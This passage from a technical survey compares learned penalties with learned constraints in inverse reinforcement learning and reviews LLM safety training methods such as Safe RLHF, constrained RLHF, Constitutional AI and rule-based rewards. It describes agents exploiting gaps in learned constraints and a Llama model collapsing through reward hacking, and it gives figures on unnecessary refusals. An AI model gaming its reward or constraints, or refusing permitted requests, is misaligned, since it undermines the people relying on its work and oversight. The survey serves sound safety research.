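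The constrained agent is right in this example because the state really is forbidden. If the state were a cobbled street that drivers avoid for comfort, a penalty of 1.5 might describe their preference accurately, and taking the street in the new task would be correct. The detour in the original task is consistent with either a prohibition or a preference.

A single penalty may be unable to explain two tasks that share a constraint. Suppose the operator doubles the delivery car's reward per trip. With the limit of 0.5 contacts, the best policy is still to drive fast on 21 per cent of days. A penalty makes this mix optimal only if fast and careful driving score the same. Fast driving must therefore lose 10 more points per day than careful driving at the old rate and 20 more at the new one, so no fixed penalty works for both. Lindner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, which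 holds even when the rewards are known. Kim and colleagues point out that it does not apply to their method, which gives each task its own multiplier for the shared cost.

### Carrying the penalty over as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues reply that a designer doesn't have to reuse the learned function as a penalty. They argue that it is the same function, up to a constant factor, that a three-level method would learn, so the designer can use it as the cost function in a new constrained problem and fit a new multiplier. In the example with two paths, the learned cost of the forbidden state is 1.5, and the designer sets the limit at zero. The agent enters the state at first in the new task, so the multiplier rises. Once it exceeds about 1.33, the shorter path is worth less than 8 and the agent takes the other one.

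Liu and colleagues doubt that this saves any work. They argue that separating the cost function from the learned penalty requires the best multiplier for the original task, and that finding this multiplier requires solving the constrained problem.

The scale often does not matter, which weakens this objection. A limit of zero forbids the same behavior whether the cost is 1 or 1.5. With a soft limit, the designer can use the expert's average cost as the threshold, as Kim and colleagues do when they learn from a single task. Suppose the true limit is 0.5 contacts per day and the algorithm has learned a penalty of 5.26 per contact. An expert at that limit has an average learned cost of 2.63 per day. Limiting the learned cost to 2.63 is the same as limiting contacts to 0.5, and the designer can calculate this threshold without knowing the multiplier.

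A limit of zero may be harder to use with a neural network, because its output is rarely exactly zero even for harmless steps. Someone has to choose a small positive limit instead, and a limit that is too low could stop the agent from doing anything. Hugessen and colleagues argue for reusing the function this way but did not test it in a new task.

### How much data each method needs

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches mathematically. They calculated how many samples are enough to learn a penalty or a cost function to within an error ε, when the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state and what each action leads to. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are

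$$n_{\text{penalty}}\le\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{constraint}}\le\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$$

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The second bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

A constraint learner needs the extra samples to work out which of the avoided actions would have earned more reward than the expert's choice, since only those need to be banned. It has to estimate this for every action, while a penalty learner only has to find a penalty that makes the expert's choices optimal.

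Both formulas are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a constraint takes more data. But the penalty method did learn faster in Yue and colleagues' simulations.

### Safety in a new task

Yue and colleagues also proved that, for hard constraints, a sufficiently accurate learned cost function keeps the agent from taking any forbidden action that earns more reward than the expert's choice in both the old task and the new one. The guarantee does not cover dangers that exist only in the new task. It also does not limit how much reward the agent gives up, and an agent could be perfectly safe by never departing from the demonstrations. A separate theorem limits this loss when the learned cost is accurate and the two environments work similarly.

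A fixed penalty has no such safety guarantee. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, the agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 10 points, and a forbidden square lies on the direct route. With a penalty of 3 on that square and a discount factor of 0.7, the direct route is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4. In the new task, the goal is worth 20 points and some moves have random results. The direct route is now worth 6.8 and the detour about 4, so the agent enters the forbidden square.

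The same pattern appeared in four larger grid worlds, where the new tasks raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the share of random moves. Agents with the old penalty entered forbidden squares, while agents with the learned constraint avoided them and earned about as much as the expert. The learned constraint also did better in a test with the half-cheetah, which used rewards 10 per cent higher and noisier observations.

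These experiments do not test Hugessen and colleagues' reply, because the penalty kept its old weight in every new task. Every new task also offered higher rewards, the change most likely to outweigh a fixed penalty. So the experiments show that reusing an old weight is risky, but they do not show that a penalty learned with the two-level method contains less information about the constraint.

Learned cost functions can also fail when the environment changes if the constraint is soft. Yue and colleagues give an example in which entering a square has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8 (ignoring discounting). A learned cost of 0.85 is slightly too low but still rules out the route through the square. In the new environment, the agent slips sideways one time in ten and misses the square. The learned cost of the route falls to 0.765, which is within the limit, but its true cost is 0.9, which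 is still over it.

Changes in reward do not affect a cost function in this way. In one grid world with a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The policy with the fixed penalty became unsafe at 1.6, while the policy with the cost function stayed safe throughout.

### Do "don'ts" transfer better than "dos"?

Ray and colleagues conjecture that learned constraints carry over well between tasks, and they argue for this partly by comparing constraints with rewards. They point out that a reward learned for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads, while a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building.

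Some evidence supports this. Anwar and colleagues reused a learned constraint on two other robots. Lindner and colleagues report that constraints learned from drivers with different goals transferred safely to new driving tasks, where methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly or unsafely.

But comparing a learned constraint with a complete learned reward is not quite fair. The agent with the constraint receives the correct reward for the new task, while the other agent may still be following a reward for the old one. The widget robot would do badly with doodads even if it had learned everything about widgets correctly. A fairer comparison gives both agents the new task's reward, then adds a learned constraint for one and a learned penalty for the other, as Yue and colleagues did, but the penalty then needs a new weight.

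Ray and colleagues' example also compares a general rule with a specific goal. "Do not strike a human" applies to almost every task. But some constraints are specific, such as "do not go below x = −3", which applies to one simulated track, and some goals are general, such as driving smoothly or saving energy. People may tend to express their most general requirements as prohibitions. If so, learned prohibitions would transfer well because their content is general, not because they are constraints.

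Learned rewards can also transfer to new environments if experts have demonstrated the task in environments that work in sufficiently different ways. Earlier work proved this, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on those proofs with an algorithm that chooses where to collect the next demonstration. The algorithm's guarantee covers any new environment. Varied data also helped constraint learning in Kim and colleagues' maze.

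The evidence so far supports the claim that when rewards change, a limit with a newly fitted multiplier is safer than a penalty with its old weight. This follows almost directly from how the two work. The broader conjecture, that prohibitions are easier than goals to learn in a form that transfers, remains open.

*ILCL* (2025) has a useful design for testing this question. It learns constraints in one set of environments, then trains new agents under those constraints in 4 to 10 randomly generated environments per task. It compares several constraint methods with inverse reinforcement learning, which receives extra features to help it learn the reward.

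A direct test of the conjecture could give the same human demonstrations to three learners. One would learn a constraint with the three-level method, and two would learn a penalty with the two-level method. The experimenters would then test all three on new tasks, changing the size of the rewards, the goal and the way the environment works one at a time. In these tasks, one penalty would keep its old weight and the other would become a constraint with a new multiplier. The experimenters would record both violations and lost reward. If the penalty with a new multiplier did as well as the learned constraint, designers could use the simpler training method without losing safety.

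To separate the form of a requirement from its content, the test would also need general goals, such as driving smoothly, and narrow prohibitions, such as staying out of one street. Some demonstrators should avoid a street only because they dislike it. The experimenters could then count how often a constrained agent takes a long detour that none of the demonstrators would have wanted.

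## What does a learned constraint capture, and where does it fail?

Safe demonstrations show where people went, and a known reward suggests where they would have gone without the constraint, but much of the constraint remains undetermined. Even with unlimited data, the learned constraint can depend on the vehicle the demonstrators drove. It can also contain gaps that an agent will use if they lead to more reward.

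### Many constraints explain the same behaviour

Suppose a town has 100 streets. In recordings, delivery drivers used 30 of them, and a ban on another 5 explains all their detours. Each of the other 65 could be open or closed without changing any driver's best route. If the drivers always chose the best route, 2⁶⁵ (about 37 billion billion) different constraints fit the recordings equally well.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid in which an expert walks around the middle. They draw three different forbidden regions, each of which explains the path. Only the forbidden squares in the central row matter much, because the expert takes extra steps to avoid them.

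Learners therefore need a rule for choosing among the constraints that fit. Scobee and Sastry's greedy method looks for a small set of bans that explains most of the behaviour, so when it errs, it usually permits too much. In the town, it would ban the 5 streets and allow the other 65, including any closed streets that no driver had a reason to use.

For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is a penalty on the total cost it assigns, like the term that Anwar and colleagues add. The network misses real bans if the penalty is too heavy, and forbids most of what was not in its training data if the penalty is too light. Hugessen and colleagues' method risks forbidding too much because it limits the cost only on steps that the demonstrators took.

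Bayesian methods estimate how probable each constraint is, and several then use the average. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average constraint may be less strict than the true one. Its method lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

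Their example is a lane change. Let φ be the share of people who would judge it safe. If every value of φ is equally likely at first, some invented numbers of judgements give these estimates:

| Judgements | Average estimate of φ | Lower limit of φ with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 safe, 0 unsafe | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 39 safe, 9 unsafe | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 399 safe, 99 unsafe | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Suppose the car may only make lane changes that at least 70 per cent of people would accept. A learner that uses the average permits this lane change in all three cases, but one that uses the lower limit forbids it in the first. The actual method uses a neural network to estimate the distribution by comparing the lane change with each demonstration, without collecting people's judgements, so the stated confidence is only as accurate as the network's estimates.

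With few demonstrations, this method produces a very strict constraint, and the agent may receive little reward. Subramanian and colleagues use this reward to judge whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy under the constraint receives less reward than the user needs, the user should collect more demonstrations, which allow a looser constraint at the same level of confidence.

### Where failure becomes inevitable

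Qadri and colleagues proved that even a perfect learner recovers a larger set of states than the failures the demonstrators were avoiding, so more demonstrations would not solve this problem. In their example, a driver crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The learner instead recovers every state from which the car will hit one whatever the driver does next. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube.

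Ignoring reaction time, the delivery car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v with braking deceleration a. At 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 10 metres. If the car is 8 metres from a wall at that speed, on a road too narrow to turn, it has not crashed yet but cannot avoid crashing. A safe driver never enters that state or collides, so a learner trained on safe driving cannot tell the two apart.

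A policy that always avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, since entering the tube leads to failure. A policy that avoids the tube must also avoid the failure set, since the tube contains it. The two constraints therefore allow exactly the same policies, and the best policy is the same under both, so it is impossible to tell from an expert's behaviour which constraint the expert had in mind.

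The second step shows that an exact learner selects the tube. The learner compares the states that an unconstrained agent visits with the states that the expert visits. The best classifier for telling them apart gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ measures how often each of them visits state s. The proof assumes that both act with some randomness, so the agent sometimes visits every state, and the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube. Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else the score is finite, so the states with infinite cost are exactly the tube.

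No real driver visits every safe state, but Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of several tasks together cover more of these states, which makes the assumption less demanding. They tested the result with a simulated car that had to drive round a circular obstacle, using demonstrations from trained agents with about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car could change speed and direction quickly, while the other had much weaker controls.

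In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a standard solver had calculated from the true obstacle. The remaining errors probably came from parts of the space that the demonstrations did not cover. The forbidden region was larger for the less agile car, which has to start turning earlier. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Much of the earlier work used agile robots, which may be why the difference between the tube and the obstacle had attracted little attention.

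Recovering the tube can help if the agent drives the same car, because the agent does not have to crash to learn that approaching a wall too fast is dangerous. Qadri and colleagues compare this to learning a value function, which predicts future reward, instead of the reward itself. A value function makes planning easier in one system but is harder to transfer to another.

### Giving the limit to a different car

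Suppose the operator transfers the limit to a heavier car that brakes at only 2.5 m/s². This car needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If it starts braking at the edge of the learned forbidden region, 10 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

The limit is unsafe here because the car uses it as a ready-made check of which states are safe. A safety filter works similarly, overriding the usual controller only when the controller's next action would leave the safe region. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* trains such a filter from a learned constraint, but for the same system the demonstrators controlled.

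A car that accounts for its own brakes when planning is in less danger. It treats the learned region as an area it must never enter and works out when to slow down. At low speed the region shrinks to the wall, so the heavier car can stay out of it only by starting to brake 20 metres away, which is the correct distance.

Qadri and colleagues analysed the transfer of constraints between systems under this kind of planning. As long as some policy could satisfy the constraint, the transfer either did no harm or made the agent too cautious. For example, with the heavier car's limit, the lighter car starts slowing at 20 metres when 10 would do.

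They suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. If three cars approach a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 2.5, 5 and 10 m/s², their constraints forbid the last 20, 10 and 5 metres before the wall. The overlap is the last 5 metres, so the result is still the tube of the car with the best brakes, though it is much closer to the wall itself.

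Another suggestion is to learn the constraint from features that mean the same thing for every system. One such feature might be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Both cars must keep it above zero, even though they need different distances to stop. But somebody would have to think of this feature and calculate it correctly for each car.

### What a limit hides about the reward

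*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse of the usual problem, where the constraints are known and the learner has to infer the reward. Its results show how a constraint and a reward can be confused, although they do not identify constraints.

One of their examples involves two roads across town. The fast road is worth 2 points more than the slow one, and drivers choose between them noisily, as the maximum entropy model describes. Without a limit, they would take the fast road on 88 per cent of trips. The operator allows it on at most 75 per cent of trips, so they take it on 75 per cent.

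Without a limit, an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.10 points, would lead drivers to take the fast road on 75 per cent of trips. With the limit, any advantage of 1.10 or more produces the same behaviour, so a learner that accounts for the limit can infer only that the advantage is at least 1.10. A learner that ignores the limit infers exactly 1.10. If the operator then lifts the limit, this learner predicts no change, although drivers will take the fast road on 88 per cent of trips.

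Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that this ambiguity is general. Without constraints, maximum entropy methods recover the reward up to the potential-based shaping described earlier. Each limit the expert has reached adds another way to change the reward without changing the expert's behaviour.

To guarantee that a learned reward leads to the right policy under all limits and all small changes in how the environment works, the learner has to recover the reward exactly, except for an added constant. Demonstrations from one environment cannot provide that much information if the learner considers every possible reward function.

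Restricting the rewards a learner considers can help it recover the true reward. In a 36-square grid with two known limits, one learner considered only rewards on the 20 edge squares, where the true rewards were. It recovered the reward almost perfectly, and its policy remained optimal when the researchers removed the limits. A learner that considered rewards on all 36 squares scored 0.002 below the optimum, and two that had ignored the limits scored 0.29 and 0.59 below it.

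A limit that nobody reaches has no effect on behaviour, so its exact value can't be learned from recordings of behaviour. For example, if drivers want to take the fast road on only 60 per cent of trips, any limit on its use from 60 to 100 per cent fits the recordings.

### When the assumed reward is wrong

If the assumed reward is wrong, the learned constraint can be wrong too. Suppose the operator set no limit, and drivers take the fast road on 75 per cent of trips because it is worth only 1.10 points more to them. If the designer assumed an advantage of 2 points, the learner predicts 88 per cent and infers a limit that does not exist.

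The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the limit of 75 per cent is real and the true advantage is 2 points, but the designer has assumed 1.10. The drivers' choices exactly match the learner's predictions, so it infers no limit. If the operator later doubles the assumed reward for using the fast road, the car will take it on about 90 per cent of trips.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes the first kind of error in its method, which compares the expert with a reference controller instead of a reward. If the expert departs from that controller for reasons other than safety, the learner may mark safe states as forbidden. For example, if a driver takes a detour every day to pass a friend's house, the learner may mark the direct street as dangerous.

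### Staying among policies known to be safe

The method of Lindner and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not need to know the reward. Its rule of allowing only mixtures of the demonstrators' average features can make it extremely cautious, as an example with two drivers shows:

| | Minutes of speeding per trip | Near misses per trip | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 2 | 0.1 | yes |
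| Second driver | 0 | 0.3 | yes |
| Equal mixture of the two | 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| New policy | 0 | 0.1 | no |

The method does not allow the new policy, even though the policy matches the better driver on each measure. No mixture of the two drivers has the policy's averages, and the method does not assume that less speeding or fewer near misses are safer. It would allow the policy only if the demonstrations included another driver with those averages, or a set of drivers whose mixture had them.

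Lindner and colleagues proved that, with enough varied demonstrations, the allowed set eventually includes the best safe policy for tasks like those demonstrated. This result requires demonstrators who are optimal or noisily rational, whereas the safety guarantee requires only that they are safe. Learning the allowed set may take a very large number of demonstrations because the true safe set can have many corners, on the order of 100,000 with 10 constraints and 10 features.

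In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough for a simulated car at a four-way intersection. The method learned from artificial drivers turning left or right, and the car then had to go straight across. It stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. When the set of allowed policies was small, the training algorithm sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car waited before the intersection instead.

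The method also stayed safe when aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones in the surrounding traffic, while exact copies of the demonstrators' policies became unsafe. The learned limits apply to features such as crashes and speed, so a policy that causes more crashes in the new traffic is no longer allowed. The method's safety depends on having features for everything that matters, and on every demonstrator having been safe.

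### Demonstrators who break the rule or perform badly

Real recordings will include some violations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested their effect by using random actions to make 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations break the rule. Performance fell most for the GAIL-based method and the ordinary classifier, but even Anwar and colleagues' more robust method did much worse at 80 per cent.

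Qadri and colleagues' formula suggests why. Suppose an agent that ignores the rule enters a forbidden area on every trip. If no demonstrator ever enters it, its score is infinite. If some do, the score depends on how many:

| Trips on which demonstrators enter the area | Score of the area |
|---|---|
| 0% | infinite |
| 20% | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| 50% | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| 80% | ln 1.25 = 0.22 |

A safe street that the agent uses on 60 per cent of trips and the demonstrators on 40 per cent scores ln 1.5, or 0.41. At violation rates of 20 or 50 per cent, a suitable threshold still separates the forbidden area from this street. At 80 per cent, the safe street scores higher than the forbidden area, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

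The damage also depends on the implementation, since violations almost disappeared in the similar test by Hugessen and colleagues. Both experiments used random actions, which scatter violations over many states. People probably most often break the same rule repeatedly in the same place, as when drivers exceed the same speed limit on the same road, and neither experiment tested this.

Demonstrators can also obey every rule and still perform badly. Zhang and colleagues proved that any alternative that earns more reward than the expert must break a constraint, but the proof assumes the expert is exactly optimal under a known reward. If the expert is merely competent, the better alternative may break no constraint. A car trained on a driver who has never noticed a quicker street would learn to avoid that street.

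In one of their experiments, the learner knew that the constraint limited how far back a robot could go, and had to estimate that limit from a single demonstration. For the half-cheetah, it estimated −2.98 when the true value was −3. For the ant, it estimated −2.05, which wrongly forbade almost a third of the permitted track behind the robot's zero point. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to the ant's demonstration, which was further from satisfying the mathematical conditions for an optimal path.

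### Can an agent exploit a learned constraint?

Policies trained against a reward model tend to produce answers that the model scores too highly. A constraint model could have a similar weakness if it marks some forbidden places as permitted, because training would favor entering those places whenever doing so leads to more reward.

Methods that alternate between training an agent and adjusting the constraint offer some protection against gaps in the constraint. If the agent finds a gap that the demonstrators never used, the next adjustment increases the penalty for using it. This protection ends when the constraint is no longer adjusted, and a later task may reward the agent for using a gap that was of no value during training.

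The maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of exploitation. Three methods each learned a map of the forbidden areas in four mazes. A planner then looked for the shortest route through the squares that the map marked as free, and the researchers checked the resulting path against the true map. Besides their own method, they tested ICSDICE, an earlier constraint method, and SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to produce a map. Both had extra recordings that could include violations. These are the averages over the four mazes:

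| Map used for planning | Overlap with the true forbidden areas | Reward | Time in forbidden areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 1 | −61.3 | 2.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.707 | −58.7 | 7.5% |
| ICSDICE | 0.425 | −53.2 | 18.1% |
| SMODICE, adapted | 0.379 | −49.3 | 20.3% |

The overlap is the area that both maps forbid, divided by the area that at least one forbids. Even with the true map, the simulated vehicle sometimes clipped a corner while following its route.

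The less accurate the map, the more reward the vehicle earned and the more time it spent in forbidden areas. In every maze, all three learned maps led to more reward and more violations than the true map, probably because the planner took shortcuts through forbidden areas that the maps had missed. Wrongly marking a free square as forbidden doesn't offset these errors, because it can lengthen a route but doesn't close a shortcut elsewhere.

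This is weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues have for reward models. The maze experiment compares different maps with the same planner, so it does not show whether violations increase as an agent optimises harder against one map. To test this, researchers could train an agent under a fixed learned constraint and count violations of the true one at regular intervals. If the violations kept rising while the learned cost stayed within its limit, stopping training earlier would make the agent safer.

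## Do learned constraints still matter when rules can be written in plain language?

Ordinary driving software cannot act on the sentence "leave cyclists plenty of room" until somebody turns it into numbers. A language model can read the sentence and apply it, at least roughly, so a designer might not need to learn the constraint from data. Some developers of language models train a cost model on people's judgements of harm and limit the cost with a Lagrange multiplier, while others write principles and have a model apply them.

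### A cost model for harmful answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so raters who have to pick the better answer must each decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

Dai and colleagues therefore asked raters to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

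The helpfulness rankings went into an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings went into a cost model of the same Bradley-Terry type, but rankings alone leave the zero point of the scores arbitrary, and a limit on cost needs a meaningful zero. The safe and unsafe labels supply it. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, give it a cost of zero, and treat each label as a comparison with that answer:

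$$P(\text{answer } y \text{ is harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C(y)}}$$

A positive cost C(y) means that the answer is probably harmful. A cost of 1.1 corresponds to a 75 per cent probability of harm, and a cost of −1.1 to 25 per cent. The language model then learns to maximise reward while a multiplier keeps the average cost within a limit.

The researchers trained a small open model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds, with fresh labels each time. From the second round on, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. According to human raters, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The model also became more helpful, gaining 364 points on a chess-style rating, which implies that raters would prefer its answers to the original model's about 89 per cent of the time.

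Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations.

### What a limit on average cost allows

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. This was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Costs in Safety Gym are never negative, but in their method a harmless answer has a negative cost and can offset a harmful one. Suppose harmless answers cost −3 and harmful ones 5. The average stays at or below zero as long as no more than 37.5 per cent of answers are harmful. If the designer requires an average of −2 or less, up to 12.5 per cent can still be harmful. The constraint therefore did not guarantee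 the low rate of harmful answers measured in the experiment.

The cost model also makes mistakes. In the third round it correctly classified 86 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe, down from 96 per cent in the first.

Several later methods change the form of the limit or how it is enforced. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF (2025), which replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The method introduced in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes its answer.

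*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also process images, and keeps the adjustable multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, so researchers have not settled whether the multiplier is necessary.

### Limits on several reward models

Developers often combine several reward models, each for a different quality, into a weighted sum. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that each model stops being a good guide at a different score. Stopping training early cannot fix this, because one model may already be past its useful range while another is still improving. The best weights also depend on how long training lasts, and the sum does not show which model caused a change.

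Their remedy is to train each component up to a target and no further. The language model stays as close as possible to the original model π_ref while the average score on each component i reaches its target θ_i:

$$\min_{\pi}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)=\theta_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

This reverses the roles in ordinary RLHF, because the distance from the original model is now the objective and the rewards are constraints. Each component has its own multiplier, which can become negative, so training lowers a score that overshoots.

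Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, which had to write the next line of a conversation. One component of the reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other text-quality measures. As training raised either component, this average first rose and then fell.

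The constrained method ended with a higher average than a weighted sum, even though the weighted sum used the best weights from ten trial runs. It also maintained its performance better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent too high or too low made the results worse.

Moskovitz and colleagues add that copying the multipliers' final values into a fixed sum is not guaranteed to give the same policy. This may help explain why none of the fixed weights in *Safe RLHF* matched the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues' method needs some access to the true measure of quality to find the targets, and their experiment had only two components and no human raters.

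### Judges instead of weights

Another objection to a weighted sum is that it applies the same weights to every prompt. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, note that a weighting of 90 per cent for helpfulness and 10 per cent for harmlessness may work well for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Their method, developed at Meta, gives each type of task its own reward model and its own set of judges. Some judges are programs that check a mathematical answer or run unit tests on code. Others are language models that look for factual errors, unsafe content or unnecessary refusals.

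The model writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer fails if any judge rejects it. Training, which has no multiplier to tune, then raises the probability of high-scoring answers that passed and, in some versions, lowers the probability of low-scoring answers that failed.

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five types of task. The table compares the version that did best at programming with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single reward model. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems, and all figures are percentages:

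| | Before reinforcement learning | Single reward model | With judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no examples in the prompt | 51 | 0.2 | 63 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Unnecessary refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 |

Ordinary training almost destroyed the model's performance when the prompt contained no examples. Xu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. The model still did well when the prompt contained four examples, so it could still program. When the researchers removed the judges from their own method, its scores without examples also dropped after about 180 training steps, so the judges seem to have prevented the collapse.

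The judges did not remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness. This version refused fewer harmless requests but had more safety violations, while another version had a violation rate of only 1 per cent but refused 24 per cent of harmless requests. The experiment does not test a weighted sum directly, because the comparison model used one reward model trained on all the data together.

### From principles to a preference model

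In Xu and colleagues' method, people either wrote the judges' checks or chose a model to apply a description of the rule, so no judge learned its constraint from demonstrations. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that a list of about ten principles in plain English could replace human labels of harm.

The method has two stages:

1. A language model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. After several rewrites with different principles, the model trains on the final versions.
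2. The model writes two answers to each of many harmful requests, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a preference model, which then serves as the reward.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels of harm. It was also less evasive. In Anthropic's earlier work, raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions, and the assistant learned to give them.

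Bai and colleagues argue that principles are easier to understand than the usual tens of thousands of labels, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of so many labels. However, the principles affect the assistant only indirectly during the second stage of training, when a language model interprets them and the preference model learns from its interpretations. The reward is still a neural network, and it is as hard to check as any other.

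### Rules as yes-or-no statements

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the interpreting model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted more control at OpenAI, so they divided their policy into short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true. The total reward is

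$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+w_1\varphi_1+w_2\varphi_2+\dots+w_n\varphi_n$$

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The designers state which answers should rank above which, and an algorithm finds weights that produce this order with a margin of at least 1 point.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody asks how to build a bomb. The helpfulness model scores a polite refusal at 2, a preachy refusal at 2.5 and instructions at 4. Adding weights of −1.5 for judgemental language and −4 for forbidden content changes the totals to 2, 1 and 0, which is the right order. But these weights are penalties, so a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh them. If the helpfulness model scores forbidden instructions for another prompt at 7, their total is 3, which is more than the polite refusal gets.

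Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to adjust the grader's instructions. In a blind evaluation, members of the team compared three models:

| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
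| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that weights both columns equally. The model with rule-based rewards has the best score because it rarely refuses harmless requests, but the model trained on human ratings is safer. A developer who could accept at most 1 per cent forbidden content could use only the model trained on human ratings.

The written statements work better with some graders than with others. Given the same kind of instructions, the smallest grader judged 44 per cent of the statements correctly, which is no better than guessing, and the largest judged 94 per cent correctly. Models trained with weaker graders also refused more harmless requests. A written rule becomes a learned function when a model applies it, so how accurately the same wording is applied depends on that model's training.

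People have similar trouble with written instructions. When Mu and colleagues asked annotators to rank answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some preferred answers that gave an American hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. The first model trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in the test set, because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals.

### Rubrics and published specifications

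Rubrics extend this idea by giving each prompt its own list of criteria. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five mysterious artefacts from different cultures. The rubric contains hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts, and softer principles, such as using engaging language. Usually one language model writes the rubric and another grades the answers. According to Lambert, training on rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, areas where a program often cannot check the answer.

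A hard rule acts as a constraint only if the trainer rejects any answer that breaks it, as Xu and colleagues' judges do. One template that Lambert reproduces describes essential criteria as ones whose omission invalidates the answer, but both essential and optional criteria can have weights of up to 5. If the trainer adds up the weights, an answer that misses an essential criterion worth 5 but meets two optional ones worth 3 each scores higher than an answer that meets only the essential one.

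Graders have their own biases. Lambert describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and feedback from models as consistent but more biased. For example, language models tend to prefer their own answers. A comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model.

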